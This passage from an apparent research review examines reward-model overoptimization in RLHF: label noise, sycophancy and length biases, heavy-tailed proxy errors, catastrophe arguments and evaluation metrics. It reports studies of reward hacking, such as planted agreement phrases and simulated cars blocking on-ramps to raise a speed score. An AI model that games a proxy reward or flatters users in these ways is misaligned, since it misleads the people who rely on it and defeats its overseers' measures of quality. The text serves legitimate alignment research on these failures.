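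Other results did not transfer. Dubois and colleagues chose a KL penalty of 0.002 for PPO with simulated labels and 0.02 with human ones, although the best value also depends on the scale of the reward and on when training stops. The full simulator reproduced the learning curves better than the single GPT-4 prompt did, but the best PPO policy trained on its labels had a human win rate of 43%, no better than the starting policy's 44%. PPO reached 50% with labels from the single prompt and 55% with human labels.

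Agreement with people is not enough to validate a simulator, because the agreement rate doesn't show whether the mismatches are random or consistent. The GPT-4 prompt's verdicts varied little, so a reward model could learn them closely, including those that people would dispute. When the same prompt then judged the policies, it counted those disputed verdicts as correct. A simulator also needs to reproduce how much people's choices vary, how they are biased, and what happens when a policy is optimized against their labels.

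### What random noise does to the signal

Randomly flipping a share p of the labels multiplies a preference's margin over an even split by 1 − 2p. For example, suppose people prefer polite answers to blunt ones 60% of the time, a margin of 10 percentage points. If a quarter of the labels are flipped, the recorded share is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%, so the margin falls to 5 points.

The standard error hardly changes. For n comparisons it is about 0.5/√n, so the 10-point lead is two standard errors with 100 comparisons, and the 5-point lead needs 400. To keep the same precision, an experimenter needs 1/(1 − 2p)² times as many comparisons:

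| Labels flipped | Lead that remains | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times |
| 25% | 50% | 4 times |
| 40% | 20% | 25 times |
| 45% | 10% | 100 times |

By this measure, AlpacaFarm's 10,000 comparisons were equivalent to about 2,500 clean ones. That is close to the roughly 2,000 comparisons below which Gao, Schulman and Hilton's proxies did little better than chance, although the two set-ups differ too much to compare directly. A proxy can also be poor for reasons other than noise. Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw overoptimization with hard labels, using proxies smaller than the gold model.

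The calculation also explains why static accuracy can miss the damage. If fewer than half of the labels are flipped, the better answer still wins most of the recorded comparisons, so a reward model with enough data can still rank the answers correctly, but it will be less confident. If it fits the label frequencies exactly, the reward gap between two answers is log((1 − p)/p), which is 2.2 points with 10% of labels flipped, 1.1 with 25% and 0.4 with 40%. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) likewise found that accuracy held up until 30–40% of the labels were flipped, while the reward model's confidence changed.

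Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found the same split using HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. For a reward model with 86 million parameters, swapping 16% of the labels halved the average reward gap between preferred and rejected answers. For a model with 2 billion parameters, halving the gap took 33%. Wu then ran best-of-n up to n = 64, using a reward model trained on the original labels as the gold standard. The gain in gold reward shrank as more labels were swapped and disappeared at 50%, although the proxy's own score still rose with n.

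These noise levels are realistic. Gao, Alon and Metzler collect published noise estimates of 19–37% for human labels on one benchmark, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* puts the figure for HH-RLHF at 39%. Such estimates depend on whose judgment counts as correct. In Wu's study, 50 participants agreed with the HH-RLHF labels only 56% of the time. Wu also secretly swapped some of their choices before asking them to explain their decisions, and they missed 91% of the 200 swaps.

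Gao, Alon and Metzler tested whether the kind of random noise matters, using a gold model with 11 billion parameters and a policy with 770 million, trained with DPO. They compared random flips, sampled labels and normal noise at equal error rates, and found no significant difference in the policy's final win rate. When the error rate was below 30%, raising it by 10 points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower the win rate by 20 to 30 points. The calculation predicts this acceleration, because going from 40% to 45% cuts the effective number of comparisons to a quarter. A stronger KL penalty generally did not help. The study measured only the trained policies, so its results do not show whether noise changes the rise and fall during training.

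Aouad and colleagues tested whether label noise changes how the best achievable gold reward grows with more data. They replaced hard labels with sampled ones, which changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. The peak gold reward still grew roughly with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, although the fit was slightly looser. If the changed labels were random flips, the data would be about as informative as a ninth as many hard labels. Under a √log M law, that would lower the gain by only about 9% at 300,000 comparisons and 19% at 600. Sampled labels probably lower it less, because their errors fall mainly on pairs with similar gold rewards.

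Noise can thus change the size of an effect without changing its shape. It can also determine whether an experiment detects the effect at all, as it did in AlpacaFarm. For example, Gao, Schulman and Hilton's law for best-of-n is R(d) = d(α − βd). With the earlier values of α = 0.6 and β = 0.12, the gold reward peaks at n ≈ 1,400, so an experiment that stops at n = 1,024 shows no decline. If noise reduced α to 0.4, the formula would stay the same but the peak would move to n ≈ 43, and the same experiment would show the reward declining from there to n = 1,024.

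### Errors that point the same way

With more data, random errors average out, but the reward model learns a consistent bias more precisely. People often favour answers that are long, confident or agreeable. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) studies five such features: length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. AlpacaFarm's human labellers preferred the longer answer 62% of the time and its simulated labellers 64%, so the simulator reproduced the bias towards length fairly well.

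A systematic error is harmless if it affects all answers equally. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on ratings and found that shifting all the ratings equally hardly changed accuracy, whereas random errors gradually lowered it. The damaging errors are those that depend on a feature of the answer, because the policy can produce more of that feature.

Even a slight bias of this kind can have a large effect after optimization. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers a shift in the raters' state that raises the probability of one choice from 50% to 53%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this adds log(0.53/0.47), or 0.12 points, to the favoured answer's score. Suppose agreeing with the user earns this bonus, half of the starting policy's answers agree, and agreement is unrelated to anything else the reward model scores. With a KL penalty of size c, the optimal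 policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/c), up to a constant, where r is the answer's score. The odds of agreement therefore grow by a factor of exp(0.12/c). The share of agreeing answers rises from 50% to 77% with c = 0.1, and to 92% with c = 0.05.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this result and look for the bias in public reward models. They wrote prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer, then generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user. On 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. Best-of-n made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. They put the false beliefs in the prompts and did not alter any labels, so the experiment shows the bias in existing reward models but does not trace it to particular training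 data.

Other researchers plant the bias in the training data. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, added the words "Yes, you are right." to the preferred answer in 80% of pairs and to the rejected one in the other 20%. A reward model that scored answers only by whether they contained this phrase would pick the preferred answer 80% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the phrase would add log 4, or about 1.4 points, to an answer's score. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes a similar test that adds the phrase to a share of the training answers, such as 40%. An ordinary reward model generally had the lowest accuracy of the methods compared, particularly when the share was high.

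*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) provides the most useful comparison for judging remedies, flipping labels either at random or in favour of shorter answers. Dr.DPO, a method designed for noisy labels, was less accurate than plain DPO when length-dependent flips reached rates of 20% or more. A remedy that does well against random flips may therefore be worse than no remedy against a consistent bias. Since random flipping is the usual test, published rankings of noise-resistant methods may be a poor guide to how well those methods handle human labels.

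Wu also compared two ways of swapping 30% of the labels. Swapping the pairs with the clearest preferences left the reward signal largely intact, while swapping the closest pairs nearly destroyed it. The smaller reward model reversed 23% of its original preferences in the first case and 40% in the second. Wu's result does not contradict Gao, Alon and Metzler, whose sampled labels also err mostly on close pairs but did no special harm. A sampled label still favours the better answer more often than not, whereas Wu reversed every close pair, which is a consistent error.

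Random label noise can also leave a reward model with a consistent bias. As Wu swapped more labels, the model's scores depended more on answer length. The correlation was 0.16 with clean labels and 0.39 with half of them swapped, though the two figures appear to use different correlation measures. At 50% swapped, the labels contain no information about quality, but the reward model still ordered answers partly by length.

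Simulated annotators can have biases that nobody planted. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) used labels from Gemma, a Google model whose instructions were based on a constitution that explicitly discourages sycophancy. The reward model fitted to these labels still gave sycophancy a positive weight. An experimenter who treats such labels as noise-free makes the bias part of the gold standard.

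Most of these tests measure the reward model's accuracy. A more informative test would create two sets of labels from a gold model, one biased by a known length bonus and the other with random flips at the same overall error rate. It would then train a proxy on each set and track the gold reward as a policy optimizes against that proxy. The calculations above suggest that the random flips would mainly reduce the gain in gold reward, while the length bonus would push the policy towards longer answers no matter how many comparisons were collected.

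### Where the compared answers come from

Preference labels give information only about the answers being compared. In the standard design, both answers come from the starting policy, so the experimenter can collect all the labels before training. But during training, the policy moves towards answers that are rare or absent in the data. Tang and colleagues found that the proxy becomes less accurate on those answers, and that labelling new pairs from the current policy leads to higher peak performance. New labels are nearly free with a gold model but expensive with people, so a synthetic experiment can make constant relabelling look more practical than it is.

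Pairs can also come from other models, which may cover a wider range of quality. A wider range makes the choices easier and sampled labels less noisy. But a proxy may learn to recognize the better model's style instead of the better answer, and then reward a policy for copying that style.

The reweighting method of Ackermann and colleagues needs no new labels. It weights each old comparison by how much likelier its two answers have become:

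w = [π(a)/π₀(a)] × [π(b)/π₀(b)],

where a and b are the answers, π₀ is the starting policy and π is the current one. If one answer has become three times as likely and the other twice as likely, the comparison counts six times. In theory, this makes the old data representative of the current policy.

Such weights vary enormously in practice, and a few comparisons can dominate the rest. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raised the weights to the power 0.001 in the main language-model experiments and smoothed them further. At that power, a pair that has become a million times more likely counts only about 1.4% more. Their method also lets the policy move further by measuring the KL penalty from the previous round's policy instead of the original one. In a test with one random seed, ordinary PPO had a win rate of 59.6%, and changing only the KL penalty raised it to 67.5%. The full method reached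 68.6% with two rounds and 71.7% with three. Most of the improvement came from the new penalty, so the language-model results are weaker evidence for reweighting than the headline comparison with PPO suggests.

The shift also affects attempts to remove a bias. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a policy against a public reward model with an added penalty for length. The answers became shorter but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish removing a bias from replacing it with another, even if the experimenter knows every answer's true reward. They recommend testing a correction with best-of-n or policy training from at least two starting policies, and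 reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside accuracy. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed was reported with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias.

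## How the proxy's errors are assumed or built in

Training a reward model on preference labels produces errors as a by-product. Theorists and a few experimenters instead specify the errors directly, so that they can calculate what optimization will do. The errors they choose can determine whether overoptimization happens at all.

### Independent noise

In the simplest model, the proxy reward is the gold reward plus noise that is independent of it. Gao and colleagues derived what follows if both parts have a normal distribution. Among answers with a proxy score of x, the mean gold reward is

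μ + (x − μ − ν) × V / (V + N),

where μ and V are the mean and variance of the gold reward, and ν and N are those of the noise. Suppose both parts have mean 0 and variance 1. The formula then reduces to x/2, so a proxy score of 6 implies a mean gold reward of 3. More noise makes the line flatter, but it always rises. Under this assumption, selecting harder always helps and overoptimization cannot occur.

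The standard Cauchy distribution is also symmetrical with a single peak, but its extreme values are far more common. A Cauchy variable exceeds 6 about once in 19 draws, a standard normal one about once in a billion. If the noise is Cauchy and the gold reward stays normal, numerical integration gives a very different curve:

| Proxy score | Mean gold reward, normal noise | Mean gold reward, Cauchy noise |
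|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 10.00 | 0.10 |

With normal noise, a score of 6 most likely comes from a gold reward of 3 plus noise of 3, because a value of 6 for either alone would be extremely rare. With Cauchy noise, a noise value of 6 is not unusual, so a high score is weak evidence of a high gold reward. The mean gold reward among answers with a large score x is then about 2/x, which falls towards 0, the mean for unselected answers, as x grows. In best-of-n selection with n = 1,000, the mean gold reward is about 2.3 with normal noise and less than 0.01 with Cauchy noise.

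Cauchy noise thus makes the gold reward rise and fall much as it does with trained reward models, but it cannot explain a fall below the starting value. If the noise is independent of the gold reward, a better answer is always at least as likely as a worse one to score above any given level. Picking the answer with the highest proxy score therefore cannot, on average, give a worse answer than picking at random. If best-of-n does push the gold reward below its starting value, the proxy's errors must be related to the gold reward.

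Gao and colleagues attribute the declines in their experiments mainly to reward models failing on answers unlike their training data, such as much longer ones. They thought their policies were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They warn that stronger policies might do so, and that their scaling laws could then no longer hold.

### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

Developers often use a KL penalty to limit the harm from a proxy's errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that the penalty can fail when the errors have heavy tails. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. Normal distributions are not heavy-tailed.

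Their theorem covers text generation in which the reward depends only on the finished text. Suppose the starting policy's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed and have a finite mean. Then for any target M and any ε > 0, there is a policy with a mean proxy reward above M and a KL divergence from the starting policy below ε. If the true reward is light-tailed, a small enough divergence keeps its mean close to the starting value. The mean proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while the mean true reward hardly improves.

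For example, suppose the chance of a proxy score above t is 1/t³ for every t above 1. A policy that raised the chance of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% would raise the mean score by about 15 points, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. Raising the chance of a score above a million to one in 100,000 would give the same gain with a KL divergence of about 0.0003 nats. If the scores were normal with standard deviation σ, a policy with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats could raise the mean by at most about 0.55σ.

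The theorem requires the error to have a finite mean, which a Cauchy distribution lacks, but does not require it to be independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues cover the Cauchy case with a second theorem, about keeping only answers whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the reward, the mean true reward of the remaining answers returns to the starting average as the threshold rises.

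These policies exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy reward and the KL divergence will grow together, which would allow real improvement. A developer can also rule out the problem by capping the proxy reward. The cap can itself cause misspecification when the real stakes are heavy-tailed, as in stock trading, where an agent with capped rewards would ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one.

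Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite for light-tailed errors that are independent of the true reward. If the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises it without limit. When the proxy is the true reward plus an error, the optimal policy's weight on each answer, exp(proxy/c) for a penalty of size c, splits into exp(true reward/c) × exp(error/c). Because the error is independent, the second factor does not change the distribution of true rewards, so the error adds KL divergence without lowering the true reward. The argument fails for heavy-tailed errors because the average of exp(error/c) is infinite.

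Light tails are not enough without independence. In a counterexample from the paper, the gold reward is standard normal. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for answers with a gold reward between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. It averages zero at every level of quality, so the proxy is unbiased. Yet at very high proxy scores, nearly all the answers come from the middling group, because only they can get lucky. The mean gold reward levels off at 1 instead of growing. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the best of the middling answers need the least luck, so they dominate.)

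### A proxy that is right where the policy starts

Laidlaw and colleagues require only that the proxy correlate with the true reward over the starting policy's behaviour. Elsewhere the error can take any form and any size. From the correlation r, they derive a lower bound on the true improvement:

gold gain / σ(gold) ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain / σ(proxy) − √((1 − r²) χ²)].

The standard deviations σ are computed under the starting policy. The χ² divergence, like KL, measures how far the policy has moved. To compute it, we divide the new probability of each thing the optimized policy does by its old probability, average these ratios under the new policy, and subtract 1. The bound applies only if the optimized policy never does anything the starting policy could not have done.

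In the first five-answer example, where the proxy badly overrates answer E, r is about 0.21. With n = 2, the χ² divergence is 0.5, and the formula guarantees a gold gain of at least 0.15. The actual gain is 0.3. With n = 3, the divergence is 1.3 and the bound is −0.54, so the formula no longer guarantees a gain, and the gold reward falls by 0.3.

The guarantee depends on staying close to the starting policy. A correlation is an average over common behaviour, so it contains almost no information about rare behaviour. The χ² divergence penalizes moves towards rare behaviour much more heavily than KL does. In the heavy-tailed example, the policy with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats has a χ² divergence of about 100,000.

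Laidlaw and colleagues also measure the divergence over the situations a policy reaches, not just its choice of action in each one. In their simulator of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked similar to the starting policy action by action, but it took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. The researchers trained policies in five environments with known true rewards:

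| Environment | Starting policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on situations and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot with a gold model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

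Without a penalty, every policy ended up far below its starting point. In the traffic simulator, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps, which raised the average speed on the highway but left other drivers waiting indefinitely. The χ² penalty was the better of the two in all five environments, though only slightly for the chatbot. The figures are medians of five runs at the best penalty strength, which the researchers chose using the true reward. A developer without the true reward could not tune the penalty this way. The theory suggests a strength, but calculating it requires r, and estimating r takes at least a sample of true rewards.

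### Proxies that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study proxies that omit some of what people value. In their example, a recommendation system affects advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true reward is the sum of the four. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. With invented starting values, optimization might go like this:

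| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 17 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system neglects revenue and engagement, so shifting attention to them helps. Later, raising the proxy further loses more value in diversity and well-being than it adds.

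Under the general theorem, optimizing any continuous proxy that increases with each of its own attributes will eventually push the true reward below any chosen level, whatever the optimization method, if two conditions hold. First, for every level of true reward, the set of achievable states at or above that level must be compact, which roughly means that a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one attribute omitted from the proxy must be able to fall low enough.

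The loss here comes from competition for limited resources. If the optimizer could hold the omitted attributes constant, every gain in a suitable proxy would be a real gain. The second condition determines how large the loss is. In the table, the attributes cannot fall below zero, so the loss is modest.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) reports Neth's objection that a realistic proxy might reflect every attribute but in a simplified way. The paper shows that proxies can be disastrous without omitting anything. In one of its models, the world has finitely many states, people value each state between 0 and 1, and the proxy gives the correct value for all but a small share of them. If people value every state below 1, a single error can be enough for unlimited optimization to produce the worst state. The paper's example is a railway junction with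 four settings. People value three of them at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains collide, at 0. If a proxy is right about the first three but values the collision at 1, optimizing it will produce the collision.

This result assumes that the error falls in the worst possible place. It proves that a nearly perfect proxy can be catastrophic, but not that training is likely to produce a catastrophic one. Cross and colleagues take it as a reason to limit optimization, for example by choosing at random from the top-scoring share of actions.

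### When most goals lead to disaster

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about the true reward a proxy must contain to be safe. They consider a capable agent that knows its environment and maximizes a fixed proxy that depends only on outcomes.

Marklund and colleagues compare two robots. One is a humanoid controlled by an untrained network, which will fall over and lie there, useless but harmless. The other is superintelligent and maximizes an arbitrary reward, so it will rearrange the world to increase that reward, with results that are probably terrible for people. They call an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between these two cases. They argue that a sufficiently capable agent tends to cause a catastrophe unless its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information.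 Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still gives valuable results.

A simplified calculation shows how much information about the true reward a designer might need. Suppose that an agent with an arbitrary goal has a chance of 2^(−1,000,000) of producing an acceptable outcome. Each bit of information can at most double that chance, so the designer needs about a million bits. The preference label from one comparison supplies at most one bit, so 100,000 comparisons would be far too few. The real initial chance is unknown, and if it were 2^(−1,000), 100,000 comparisons might be plenty.

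The crucial assumption is that almost every goal a capable agent might pursue leads to something much worse than doing nothing. Aouad and colleagues also reason about information, but with their normally distributed gold rewards, an agent with a useless proxy picks an average answer and does no harm. Treating a useless proxy as harmless is reasonable for best-of-n but less so for reinforcement learning, because most possible text is gibberish and reinforcement learning can move the policy towards text that the starting policy would almost never write.

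### Errors written in by hand

Some experimenters use real text but add the proxy's error themselves. For one test in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, the researchers generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and treated a reward model's scores as the true reward. The proxy matched these scores except for the best 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of summaries, where the researchers made it a decreasing function of the true reward, so the best summaries in that group received the lowest proxy scores.

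As n increased, the true reward under best-of-n rose and then fell. The main remedy was soft best-of-n, which draws n answers and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(λ × proxy score). With λ = 0, every answer is equally likely to be picked, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. An algorithm called HedgeTune finds the best setting from a sample of true rewards. When the error affected only the top 5%, tuned soft best-of-n beat ordinary best-of-n by about 10% once n reached about 50.

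This shows that the remedy can handle an error at the top of the scale if someone supplies true rewards for tuning, but it is not evidence that real reward models make this kind of error. The error is also mild. As n grows, best-of-n converges on the summary with the highest proxy score, which by construction is the worst of the altered group but still better than 80–95% of the pool. A real exploit can be worse than an average answer.

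The test also favours caution, because the proxy is wrong only at the top. Suppose instead that the true reward is 1 for answers between the 50th and 60th percentiles of proxy score and for the top 1%, and 0 for all others. Best-of-n then gives a mean true reward of 0.11, 0.13, 0.10 and 0.63 for n = 1, 2, 5 and 100. Stopping at the first peak, n = 2, would miss most of the gain. Moving the error changes which strategy does best, much as adding one term to the IHDP formulas changed which estimator did best.

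This example is also a counterexample to a theorem in the paper, which states that the best-of-n curve has at most one turning point for any bounded, non-negative true reward. The theorem needs a further condition, for example that the true reward rises and then falls at most once as the proxy score increases. The hand-made error roughly meets this condition, so the experiment could not have shown that the theorem fails without it.

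A second experiment in the paper uses learned proxies. The researchers trained reward models with 44 million parameters on labels from AlpacaFarm's reward model, using 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with and without 25% label noise, and four random seeds for each combination. Each proxy then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. The resulting curves had several shapes:

- Some rose and then fell, most clearly when the labels were noisy and the comparisons few.
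- Some fell from the start, so picking an answer at random was best.
- Some, with noisy labels and 20,000 or 80,000 comparisons, stayed flat or fell at first and then rose suddenly at large n.

Where the true reward rose and then fell, a suitable λ kept it near its peak. These results are better evidence about reward models than the first test, because nobody chose the shape of the error. The same training recipe can evidently produce different kinds of error. The curves that fell from the start rule out independent noise for those proxies, heavy-tailed or not, because best-of-n cannot do worse than chance under such noise.

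### What measurements of reward models show

Kwa and colleagues tested two openly available reward models for heavy tails, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores looked approximately normal, and so did Starling's scores on the Llama texts. The Llama texts matter more than the random tokens because they resemble what a real policy writes. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with a heavier tail than a normal distribution.

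Random sampling rarely finds extreme scores, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring text with a method designed for attacking language models. The best text they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the Llama model was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that produced this text 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 points. In catastrophic Goodhart, by contrast, a policy gains an enormous reward with almost no KL divergence.

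The evidence favours light tails for these two models, but it has gaps. A sample of 16,000 texts shows the tail only about as far as best-of-16,000 sampling would reach, a KL divergence of 8.7 nats, and reinforcement learning often goes further. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible sequences. Kwa and colleagues also measured the rewards, not the errors, because they had no true reward for comparison. A light-tailed reward makes a light-tailed error likely but does not prove it.

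Light tails alone would not justify the normal-noise formula, which also requires the errors to be independent of the true reward. Light-tailed, independent errors would not cause overoptimization, yet trained reward models show it repeatedly. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on the true reward, though they do not rule out heavy tails in other reward models, including OpenAI's. The learned proxies whose curves fell from the start are more direct evidence of dependence. Dependent errors are therefore the most plausible assumption for trained reward models, but this assumption does not specify which answers a given model will overrate or by how much.

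Researchers could measure the error better with few new resources, because about ten million answers in the experiment with learned proxies already have both a gold score and proxy scores. They could put the scores on a common scale, subtract one from the other, and see how heavy the tails of the error are and how the error varies with quality, at least relative to that gold model.

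## What is measured, and when

An optimization run produces a whole curve of proxy and gold rewards, but researchers usually compare reward models or remedies by one number per run. They have several to choose from:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Static accuracy | Share of test pairs that the proxy orders correctly before optimization |
| Peak gold reward | Highest gold reward at any point in the run |
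| Final gold reward | Gold reward at the point where the run stops |
| Gap | Proxy reward minus gold reward, on a common scale |
| Win rate | Share of prompts on which a judge prefers the policy's answer to a rival's |
| Policy regret | Gold reward lost by optimizing the proxy instead of the gold reward itself |

Suppose the starting policy has a mean gold reward of 0, and optimizing the gold reward directly raises it to 2. Optimizing a proxy instead raises the gold reward to 1.5, but it then falls to 1 while the proxy reward climbs to 3. The peak gold reward is 1.5 and the final gold reward is 1. The gap between the final proxy and gold rewards is 2, and the regret relative to optimizing the gold reward directly is 1, or half of the attainable gain. Final reward and regret always rank two proxies the same way if the gold model and starting policy are the same, but the peak and the gap can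 rank them differently.

### Two remedies whose curves cross

Take two invented remedies for overoptimization under best-of-n, with gold rewards that follow Gao and colleagues' law, where d is the square root of the KL divergence:

- remedy A: d(0.8 − 0.2d)
- remedy B: d(0.5 − 0.08d)

| n | KL (nats) | Gold reward, A | Gold reward, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
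| 1,024 | 5.9 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 12,500 | 8.4 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.53 | 0.78 |

The curves cross at n ≈ 1,400, so A would look better in an experiment that ends at n = 64, as Eisenstein and colleagues' did, and B would look better in one that ends at n = 12,500, as Coste and colleagues' did. A's peak gold reward is slightly higher, at 0.80 compared with 0.78 for B.

The right measure depends on how a developer will decide when to stop. A developer who can check the policy against human judgments along the way can stop near the peak, so peak gold reward is relevant. One who must fix n in advance may prefer B, because it loses little if n is too large.

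Peak gold reward is also biased upward, because the highest of several noisy measurements is usually too high. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each measurement has an independent standard error of 0.05, the best reading will be about 0.08 too high on average. With 100 checkpoints, it will be about 0.13 too high, so a remedy that is measured more often gains an unfair advantage. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the checkpoint on one set of prompts and scoring it on another.

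### The horizontal axis

Comparing two remedies at the same point requires a measure of how far each run has gone. KL divergence from the starting policy works well within one method but is misleading between methods, partly because some changes raise KL without affecting quality. If 1% of the starting policy's answers open with "Sure!" and the new policy always opens that way but is otherwise unchanged, its KL is log 100, or 4.6 nats, which is higher than the KL of best-of-64 sampling.

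Even the unit can be unclear. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions with a flawed reward and logged these values early in training:

| Training step | KL | Proxy reward | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.35 | 50% |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.34 | 44% |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.09 | 33% |

Measured accuracy falls sharply while the logged KL from the starting policy is only 0.0073 nats. This KL is probably an average per token, which would give an answer of 300 tokens a KL of about 2 nats. If it were measured over whole answers, the probability of any event could change by at most √(0.0073/2), or 6 percentage points, which is less than the measured fall. Chance may also explain part of the fall, because each accuracy comes from only 84 questions.

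Training steps are easy to count, but results after a fixed number of steps depend on both the quality of the reward and the speed of learning. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that learning is slow when a reward model gives the starting policy's answers nearly equal scores, even if it ranks them correctly. A less accurate reward model can therefore produce a better policy in the same number of steps.

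The proxy score is a better axis for comparing two optimizers that share a proxy. It does not suit comparisons between different proxies, because a one-point gain may be easy to achieve under one and hard under the other.

### How well accuracy predicts regret

Static accuracy takes the least compute to measure because it requires no policy training. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well it predicts policy regret. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and the same preference data, but flipped a different share of the labels for each. Each model served as the gold model with the other nine as proxies, which made 90 gold-proxy pairs. They measured each proxy's accuracy on RewardBench, a public set of test pairs, and then optimized a policy against each model with best-of-1,280 and with PPO. They scored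 each proxy by dividing the gain in gold reward from optimizing the proxy by the gain from optimizing the gold model itself.

The Spearman correlation between accuracy and this score was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, which seems harsh for the best-of-n figure. But the most accurate proxy often did not produce the best policy. Wen and colleagues averaged the reciprocal of its policy's rank, which would give 1 if the policy always ranked first and 0.5 if it always ranked second. The average was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO.

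If the proxy's errors were independent normal noise, its accuracy would determine what share of its gain is real gold gain. Wen and colleagues solve this case numerically, but the share is simply sin²(π(accuracy − ½)), which is 50% at an accuracy of 75% and 90% at an accuracy of 90%. Their best-of-n results included clear outliers from this relationship. Gold reward hardly fell for any proxy when the gold model was trained on unflipped labels, but with a gold model trained on 15% flipped labels it fell for nearly all of them, including proxies with accuracy similar to those in the unflipped case.

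They also changed the test set to see what makes accuracy more informative:

| Choice | Under best-of-n | Under PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Take all answers from the policy being optimized | Correlation falls from 0.75 to 0.64 | Rises from 0.61 to 0.65 |
| Use five answers per prompt instead of two | Rises from 0.64 to 0.66 | Rises from 0.64 to 0.67 |
| Choose the quality of the paired answers | Middling against poor works best | Good against middling works best |
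| Test on maths to predict regret on maths | 0.61, against 0.24–0.34 for other test categories | 0.15, no better than other categories |
| Paraphrase the test prompts | Little effect | Correlation weakens |

The third row makes sense because PPO pushes the policy further, so the proxy must distinguish between good answers. Extra answers per prompt require more labeling. When Wen and colleagues held the number of noisy comparisons fixed, the benefit of extra answers shrank quickly under best-of-n and was not significant under PPO.

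Raising the KL penalty from 0 to 0.05 moved two measures used to judge accuracy in opposite directions. The Spearman correlation under PPO rose from 0.48 to 0.67, but the score for the most accurate proxy's rank fell from 0.52 to 0.40. With the same reward models and no penalty, the main experiment had given a correlation of 0.61 rather than 0.48, so differences of 0.1 between such correlations may mean little.

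### Errors that do no harm

Accuracy was a much weaker predictor in a more varied comparison. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models against each of 13 public reward models, with three runs per combination and a separate reward model as the gold standard. The correlation between accuracy and gain in gold reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Wen and colleagues' proxies had differed only in label noise, which probably made accuracy a better predictor.

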